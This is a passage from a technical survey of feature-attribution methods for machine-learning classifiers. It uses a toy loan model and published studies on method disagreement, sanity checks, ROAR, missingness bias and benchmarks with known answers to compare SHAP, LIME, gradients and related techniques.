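In the loan file with a copied record, the original model adds 0.2 × record to the score, while a second model adds 0.1 × record and 0.1 × copy. Both models give every real applicant the same score because the two columns always match. Yet interventional replacement gives the record 0.1 and the copy 0 in the original model, and gives each 0.05 in the second. The difference comes entirely from applications in which the columns don't match, which never occur in reality. Conditional replacement gives each column 0.05 in both models. A dishonest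 developer can exploit interventional replacement's reliance on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which a classifier discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so its explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

Other researchers have tried to settle the matter using causal knowledge. One proposal averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so a redundant effect gets no credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but measures how the average prediction would change if someone intervened in the world to set a feature to its value. If the lender's staff copy the fourth column from the record, setting the copy wouldn't alter the record, so the copy gets 0. If they instead fill in the record from the fourth column, each gets 0.05. The distinction is sensible, but the analyst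 must know how the features cause one another, which can't be learned from query access to the classifier.

Interventional replacement is usually the better choice for an operator who wants to know how a classifier used the entries in one file, provided the altered files remain reasonably realistic. The software's name is not enough to tell which kind of replacement it uses, since Kumar and colleagues list both a conditional and an interventional version of TreeSHAP. Even the conditional version assigns no influence to the unused copy in the loan file, because a tree that never splits on a column contains no information about it.

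## Why the methods disagree about the same decision

The loan applicant with full marks has one file, one score and one approval. Even on such a simple model, the attributions for that approval differ a lot:

| Method | Salary | Savings | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient; gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Removing one feature at a time, zeros | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Replacing one feature at a time, random values | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
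| LIME, narrow kernel (width 0.66) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| LIME, very wide kernel, forced through the true score | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, zeros | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, random values | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values for the decision, random values | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

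These calculations are all correct, and most of the differences between them come from three choices: how a method removes features, which altered versions of the input it considers (the neighbourhood), and how it summarizes the changes in the score.

Shapley values depend on how features are removed. They rank salary and savings above the record when zeros replace the removed features, but all three tie when random values do. LIME depends on the neighbourhood, so it puts the record first with a narrow kernel and last with a wide one. Removing one feature at a time gives a different result from Shapley values, even when both use zeros, because the two methods summarise the effects of removal differently. Only Shapley values count the case where salary and savings are both missing. The last row differs because it explains the approval instead of the score, and the record never decides an approval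 when every feature is either 0 or 1.

### One scheme for many methods

*Explaining by Removing* describes 26 methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarize each feature's effect. A method can remove a feature by setting it to zero, blurring part of an image, substituting values drawn from the data, or training a separate model without it. The behaviour measured can be the output for one input or the error over a whole dataset. The three choices are independent, and the paper combines them in its experiments to create more than 60 new methods.

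Two image methods, occlusion and RISE, can rank the same features in opposite orders because they summarize the model's outputs differently. Occlusion blanks out one part of the image at a time and records the drop in the output. RISE blanks out random sets of parts and scores each part by the average output when that part is visible. On the loan model, with missing features set to zero, occlusion gives the three features scores of 0, 0 and 0.2. RISE gives them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 if all eight versions of the file are equally likely.

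Input gradients don't remove anything, so they fall outside this scheme. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, cover them with a broader one, in which each method fits a simple model g to the classifier f near the input x₀:

g* = argmin over g in G of the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random change to the input, Z is the distribution of such changes (the neighbourhood), and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. G is the family of linear models, and the coefficients of the best one are the attribution. Eight methods fit this scheme:

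| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | the input plus random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the input plus random noise | slopes |
| Input gradient | the same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | the input scaled by a fraction from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the same, with fractions very close to 1 | slopes |
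| LIME | features switched on or off, few changes weighted most | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | features switched on or off, Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | outputs |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of switching them off. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme. Removing one feature at a time counts as a type of neighbourhood in this scheme but as a type of summary in *Explaining by Removing*, so the boundary between neighbourhood and summary is partly a matter of convention.

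The scheme also shows a difference in units. For the applicant with a salary of 0.2, savings of 0.1 and a perfect record, the loan model is linear from an empty application to this one, so curvature cannot explain the differences between the methods' results. Yet the input gradient is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients all give 0.16, 0.08 and 0.2. As with the two investments earlier, the gradient measures sensitivity and the other methods measure contribution. Salary therefore ties for first place by sensitivity and comes second by contribution, although both rankings describe the model correctly.

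Han and colleagues propose that if the classifier is itself linear, an explanation should return its coefficients. For continuous features, this favours gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. They also warn that on/off methods can miss a model's behaviour entirely. If the output follows a wave that is at zero both when the feature is absent and at its actual value, switching the feature off changes nothing. But their rule is of limited help with nonlinear models, where the user still has to choose a neighbourhood. For the applicant with full marks, following it would mean using the gradient, which gives salary and savings no credit.

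### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst-case error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation has a large error and building a neighbourhood that contains it.

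For the loan model, d is 0.2. The gradient for the applicant with full marks gives the formula 0.8 + 0.2 × record, which is exact for small changes but gives 1 instead of 0.2 for someone with a perfect record and no salary or savings. LIME with a very wide kernel gives 0.2 + 0.4 × salary + 0.4 × savings + 0.2 × record. This formula is never off by more than 0.2, but it is off by that much for some applicants, including the one it is supposed to explain.

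The theorem amounts to the fact that a straight line can't follow a bent function everywhere, so it doesn't predict how much any two methods will disagree. Its practical lesson is that the method that does best in a comparison depends heavily on the test. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked least important. If the ranking was correct, the output should have changed little. When they set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best.

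### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, 21 had often seen the methods disagree, and 24 thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. They worried instead about explanations that had different top features, ordered the features differently, or gave the same feature opposite signs. For example, a past bankruptcy might count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

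Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news text and photographs.

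On a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Han and colleagues' scheme predicts this division between slopes and contributions. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

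On news text, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This overstates the disagreement, because two lists with the same words shifted by one position have a rank agreement of zero. Gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words. For photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which removed the same large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had one of 0.001.

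To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's decisions. They picked pairs with varying levels of agreement, and participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. The most common reason they gave (33%) was that one method was better in general, because of its theory or because its paper was more recent. Other reasons were that the explanation matched their intuition (32%) and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

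People who choose between explanations by intuition favour plausible ones over faithful ones. If a model relies on something unexpected, they discard the explanation that would have revealed it. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

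*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much. This would reduce operators' confusion somewhat, but agreement between methods isn't evidence that their explanations are faithful to the classifier. Four methods can all give the loan applicant's salary and savings a score of zero because they test only small changes or changes to one feature at a time.

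### Sampling noise and data preparation

Krishna and colleagues drew enough samples that more would hardly have changed the explanations, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement they found. It can account for much more in everyday use. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise before examining how a routine data preparation step affects KernelSHAP and LIME.

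Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without changing the forest, Patel then sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29.2. Patel used both methods to explain the same 120 predictions with and without the bins. To control for sampling noise, Patel also reran each method on the original data with different random seeds.

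The table shows the typical change in the score for age caused by binning, divided by the typical change from rerunning the same method. A value above 1 means that binning changed the score more than rerunning did.

| Bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.15 |
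| 5, equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

Without the control, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of binning, although four were no larger than the noise. This doesn't make LIME more dependable than KernelSHAP, because LIME was about five times noisier after Patel put their scores on a common scale, and noise that large can hide a real effect.

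KernelSHAP's response may be larger partly because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in the prediction has to appear in some feature's score. In LIME, the constant term can absorb such a change. LIME also fits a straight line across several bins, which smooths out the steps between them. Patel's experiment can't separate these possible causes.

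Depending on the bins, the forest's predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than noise would normally produce even though the class stayed the same. The order of the features was also stable, and the top three were usually identical, so a reader who wants only a shortlist would probably notice no change. But an operator who tells someone how much their age counted could give a quite different figure after a seemingly harmless change to the data. The experiment covers one feature of one model, so the size of the effect may differ for other features and models.

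### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A zero in the loan file stands for an applicant with no salary, and the formula handles it sensibly. But real brain scans don't contain black squares where brain is missing, so the network has never learned how to respond to one. Its output may change because the image is unusual rather than because the square hides evidence.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows this with a network that correctly detects a tumour in a scan. Blacking out irrelevant patches while leaving the tumour visible flipped the prediction to "healthy". An attribution based on such masked scans would attribute the tumour diagnosis to the irrelevant patches. Masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" in general, a systematic distortion known as missingness bias.

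To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on normal inputs and on inputs with randomly removed features. They calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is zero when they match. This can miss errors that cancel out. If masking turns ten healthy scans into "tumour" and ten tumour scans into "healthy", the frequencies stay the same.

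Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores z with a linear formula, Wz + b. They fit W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the unmasked input. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each share of removed features. The fitting problem is convex, so the calculation cannot get stuck at an inferior solution.

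Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs or changing its architecture, both of which require far more resources. Using a tree model's built-in support for missing values, an obvious remedy, made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. On brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the prediction better on their own after MCal's correction.

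MCal needs the model's raw class scores, which many commercial language models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. The corrected classifier also differs from the original, so its attributions are faithful to the system in use only if the operator deploys the correction too. Finally, the fitting pushes the classifier to keep its answer under any masking, even when the masked patch contains the tumour and the answer should change.

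### What complete attributions can't reveal about changes

Even with perfect removal and no noise, an operator may not be able to answer their question from a score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap from the reference. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

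Three lenders who look only at salary are enough to show the disagreement. The applicant's salary is 0.5, the reference salary is 0, and the question is whether a rise to 0.6 would help.

| Lender's formula | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Attribution | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: salary | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B: the smaller of 1.5 × salary and 1 − salary | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C: the larger of salary and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

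With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. Lenders A and B therefore get the same attribution, even though a rise in salary helps with A and hurts with B. Lenders A and C treat every salary above 0.4 identically but get different attributions because their scores at 0 differ. Linearity extends the problem to models with more features, since each term in a sum keeps the attribution it would have alone.

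Under the general theorem, any attribution of a feature can occur with any behaviour near the input in some model. In the worst case, a rule such as "if the score is above 0.3, raising this feature helps" is no better than guessing, because it is no more likely to flag a feature that helps than one that doesn't.

The theorem requires, first, that the feature can vary around its current value and that the reference includes values outside the range of changes the analyst cares about. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a piecewise linear function further away, as ordinary ReLU networks are. These methods still fail if we limit how fast the output can change.

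SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but meeting these requirements doesn't make their scores informative about changes. Sarpong and Commey summarize the result as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which the theorem doesn't prove.

A worst-case result might matter little if trained networks didn't behave that way in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are less worrying than they seem, because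 each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know the effect of brightening one pixel.

The theorem does not apply to some cases, including linear models. For very small changes the gradient is reliable by definition, and it would correctly distinguish lender B from the other two. For larger changes, an analyst can query the model directly, and one query with a salary of 0.6 answers the applicant's question.

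Testing a model directly takes many queries when many features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Detecting an output change of more than 1% when these features change by up to 5% takes about 20,000 queries for a success rate above 90%. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. A question about one or two features still often takes less computation to answer directly than through an attribution.

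### Credit for logically irrelevant features

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

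One example classifier has four yes/no features and outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. If all four are 0, the output is 0. Keeping features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output, and no set that leaves out any of those three does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has the largest Shapley value in absolute size, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

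When no feature values are known, the average output is 3/16. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average to 3/8, because the output can be 1 only when feature 1 is 0. The Shapley value includes this effect on the average, even though feature 1 makes no difference once the other three are known.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For 61.7% of them, at least one of the 16 possible inputs gave an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one, and for 1.9%, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature the largest score of all. Across all the functions, these problems occurred on about 10% and 0.16% of inputs, respectively.

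They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explanation. The examples support a narrower conclusion, that Shapley values computed from average outputs don't measure logical relevance. These values do divide up the difference from an average prediction, but they can badly mislead someone who takes the largest score as the reason for the decision, as SHAP's users often do.

Marques-Silva and Huang suspect that the problem comes from counting sets of features that should be excluded. Another remedy is to keep the Shapley formula but set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature then never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so its score is zero by the dummy axiom. In the four-feature example, feature 1 gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. For the loan approval, salary and savings get 1/2 each and the record gets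 0, because either salary or savings alone guarantees approval.

These scores are easy to interpret, but they are harder to compute for large models, because checking a guarantee means ruling out every exception. They are also strict. A set of features that secures approval in all but one of a million possible files has a value of 0, the same as a set with no effect.

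## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Real networks have no short formula to check an attribution against, so people often judge a heatmap by whether it picks out sensible parts of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show that this can easily mislead. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier and no training data, yet its output looked strikingly similar to the maps from some explanation methods. The edges in a photograph of a bird include the bird's outline, so a viewer who expects the bird to stand out may accept them as an explanation.

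A map can also look right but misdescribe the network, because the viewer and the network use different evidence. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from the X-rays of a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre has many more cases of cancer, and it puts a timestamp in the corner of its images. The network may learn to look for the timestamp, a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. A map that highlights a tumour would then look right to a radiologist even though the network used the timestamp, and a faithful map highlighting the corner would look like a mistake.

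Researchers have therefore devised tests that don't depend on what a viewer expects to see.

### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues set a modest requirement that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test, they took an Inception network trained on ImageNet photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until no trained weights remained. They computed new maps along the way.

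The other test uses networks trained on shuffled labels until they reproduce more than 95% of those labels. A network can do this only by memorizing its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
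|---|---|
| Input gradient | the map changes |
| Grad-CAM | the map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change |
| Guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM | almost no change |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | the map looks similar, but the signs no longer match |

The failure of guided backpropagation is consistent with Nie and colleagues' proof that the method partly reconstructs the input image. Integrated gradients and gradient times input have a milder version of this problem because they multiply by the input. The black background pixels in an image of a handwritten digit have value 0, so they score 0 for any network, and the shape of the digit is visible in the explanation.

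These two methods can pass or fail depending on how the analyst compares the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the pixel rankings stayed similar after randomization. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. An analyst who looks only at brightness could therefore mistake a randomized network's map for the trained network's.

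Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. MNIST images contain only a digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, so its saliency map can match a trained network's map even if the method is sound. Many ImageNet photographs similarly show a single centred object that matches the label.

They therefore built tasks in which training should make a network rely on a particular part of the image. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted. In another, an image could contain a shape as well as a digit; one network had to identify the shape and another the digit. In a third, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps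 for trained and untrained networks, and in the images with two objects it highlighted the correct one.

Guided backpropagation's maps therefore sometimes depend on what a network has learned. This is more a reason to doubt the test than to trust the method, because a map can depend on the model and still explain it poorly. Yona and Greenfeld warn that a careful version of the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

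Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One concerns the structural similarity index, a common way to measure how much a map has changed. For each small patch of two maps A and B, the index includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Identical patches give 1. If a method ignored the model and returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would average zero and the factor would be close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore favours noisy methods, including raw gradients.

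Their other objection is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on the lake. A faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization, so the two maps should look somewhat alike. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers in one such network, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated.

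This second objection applies only to the early steps of the test. By the end, Adebayo and colleagues had replaced every layer, and guided backpropagation's maps still hadn't changed. The test can expose a method that ignores the model on a given task, but its scores shouldn't decide which of two methods is better. Binder and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking when they covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

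### Removing the top-ranked features

Covering parts of an image is a form of deletion test. The analyst removes features in the order of their attribution scores, from the highest down, and records the output. If the ranking is faithful, the output should drop quickly. For the loan applicant with full marks, the gradient ranks the record first, while Shapley values with zeros as replacements rank salary and savings first:

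| Features removed | Score, gradient order | Score, Shapley order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gradient scores better after one feature is removed, and the Shapley values score better after two. Zhou and colleagues point out that when either of two features is enough to produce the decision, a deletion test counts whichever is removed first as useless, as it does with salary here.

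Image classifiers have a more serious problem, because a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a ResNet-50 network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images and not from lost information. This may help explain why deletion tests disagree. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) cites a comparison of such tests, all without retraining, that found "alarmingly low agreement".

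Hooker and colleagues' solution, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A bigger drop counts in the method's favour.

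They applied this to 18 variants of gradient-based methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

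### What retraining leaves open

ROAR retrains the model, so it tests a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose the lender's file again has a fourth column that copies the repayment record, and the model uses only the record. If an analyst removes the record and retrains, the new model can use the copy and do just as well. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the record didn't matter to the original model. Zhou and colleagues make this argument with two features that lead to the same accuracy.

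Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model, but argue that a drop in accuracy afterwards is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless or redundant. They suggest removing pixels in stages, since accuracy should fall sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

The ROAR paper's demonstration shows how retraining can hide what the original model did. The paper fits a linear model to 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, then removes features, starting with the other 12. As those 12 were removed, accuracy fell quickly without retraining but did not fall with it, which the paper presents as evidence for ROAR. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise. A least-squares model gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because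 they help it subtract that noise from the informative four. The original model used them, so some of the drop without retraining reflected that use. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

ROAR is also sensitive to the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds. Neither method uses information about the network. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

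| Share removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Scattered missing pixels are easy to infer from their neighbours, but a missing rectangle can hide a whole bird. By ROAR's standard, a random rectangle is therefore a much better explanation than randomly scattered pixels.

Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, although some of the differences were small. They found the same pattern with ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults. So VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad may have succeeded because their maps are more faithful, or only because the maps have a shape that scores well on the test.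 Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, the retrained network may also recognize the bird from the outline of the gap, which would count against an accurate map. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* addresses this by separating the information in the pixels from the information in the mask. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports that features with negative attributions can also distort ROAR and produce unexpectedly high accuracy after retraining, and focuses instead on removing the lowest-ranked features first.

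In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the assumption that large gradients mark useful pixels. They trained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. The difference should be positive if the assumption holds, and about zero for a random ranking. It was positive for a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers. The assumption failed badly for some other ordinary networks, but held reasonably well for networks with adversarial training.

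With tabular data, an analyst can avoid retraining by testing one feature at a time. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues did this in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (2025) for models that predict whether drilling will find oil or gas. A feature's necessity score is the share of cases in which changing only that feature changes the decision. They measured sufficiency by copying the feature's value from a case with the desired decision into cases with the opposite decision and counting how many decisions switched. LIME and SHAP sometimes ranked the features differently from both measures.

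Chowdhury and colleagues expect a feature's necessity and sufficiency to be proportional to its importance. A faithful ranking can fail this test, because a feature can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. For the loan applicant with full marks, salary has a sufficiency score of 1 but a necessity score of 0, so no single ranking can match both.

### Models with known answers

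Researchers can also test an attribution method without removing features. They build a dataset that a network can classify accurately only by using certain features, then check whether the method identifies those features.

Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of birds from pairs of similar species. They randomly gave each photograph one of two labels with equal probability, so the bird no longer predicted the label. They altered the images with one of the labels by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or changing the brightness or hue. A network that ignored the alteration would be right 50% of the time on average. Of 100 networks, 70 scored above 95%, so those 70 must have relied almost entirely on the altered region.

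Nearly all of the attribution should therefore fall inside that region, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. Evenly spread scores would have put 40% there. Results also depended on the type of alteration, and the methods often located a watermark better than the absence of one. If a network classifies an image as negative because it has no watermark, the attribution should fall where the watermark would have been.

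Zhou and colleagues also varied how often the new label matched the original one. If a proportion r of labels match, a network that uses only the bird can reach an accuracy of at most r. For a network with perfect accuracy, the Shapley values give the alteration at least 1.5 − r of the total credit. With r = 0.8, for example, the alteration should get at least 70%. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though it is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

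They ran a similar test on beer reviews, again assigning random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The model used attention, a mechanism that weights the words in a text, and people often read these weights as an explanation. Although the model was over 97% accurate, the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

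These tests work only if the network has to use the feature that the test treats as the right answer. In the earlier *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models with known relative feature importance and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues argue that if both an object and its background predict the label, a network might use only the background, so the supposed right answer could be wrong. They found this kind of problem in another dataset, of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds, where a network could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone.

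Shah and colleagues tested input gradients on BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the label is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a digit, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern that is the same in every image. The digit can be in either position. Input gradients should highlight only the block with the digit, but in ordinary networks they highlighted both. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the dataset. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

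This is stronger evidence than a poor ROAR score, because the uninformative block contains nothing that could help predict the label. But such images are much simpler than most real ones. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its entirely synthetic setting may seem primitive beside real data, but defends it as a laboratory for testing methods before people rely on them. If a method fails under these conditions, people need a good reason to trust it elsewhere, and even one that passes may still fail on harder problems.

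### A health model with readable importances

Some models trained on real data also have known feature importances, so explanations can be checked against them. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a 2022 US health survey with 442,067 respondents to detect people who had had a heart attack. One of their models was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features, so each feature's importance can be read directly from the model. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on it as if it were opaque and compared the resulting feature rankings with the model's own using Kendall's τ, the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

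| Method | Samples | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | all sample sizes tested | about 0.63 | about 81% |
| KernelSHAP | 25 | 0.724 | about 86% |
| KernelSHAP | 500 | 0.870 | about 94% |

KernelSHAP improved steadily with more samples, but LIME levelled off. About six of LIME's top ten features were in the true top ten. Sampling noise therefore can't be the main reason for LIME's errors. This fits the earlier finding that its coefficients depend on the kernel width and the bins even with unlimited samples.

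The comparison uses each feature's importance across the whole model, so it doesn't show how often LIME or KernelSHAP would misexplain one person's result. Its definition of importance also suits KernelSHAP better than LIME. When a model adds up one term per feature, a feature's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average, which is close to what the importances summarize. LIME's coefficients measure something else, so part of its gap may come from that difference rather than from error.

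The explainable boosting machine was also about as accurate as the opaque models in the study. In a case like this, an operator could use the readable model and avoid the problem.

### Agreement with experts

Localization benchmarks compare a heatmap with an area people have marked. For a chest X-ray, radiologists might outline the signs of disease, and researchers then measure how much of the heatmap falls inside the outline. This directly tests whether the map can guide a doctor's eye to the disease. It tests the map's faithfulness to the network only if the network uses the same signs as the radiologists.

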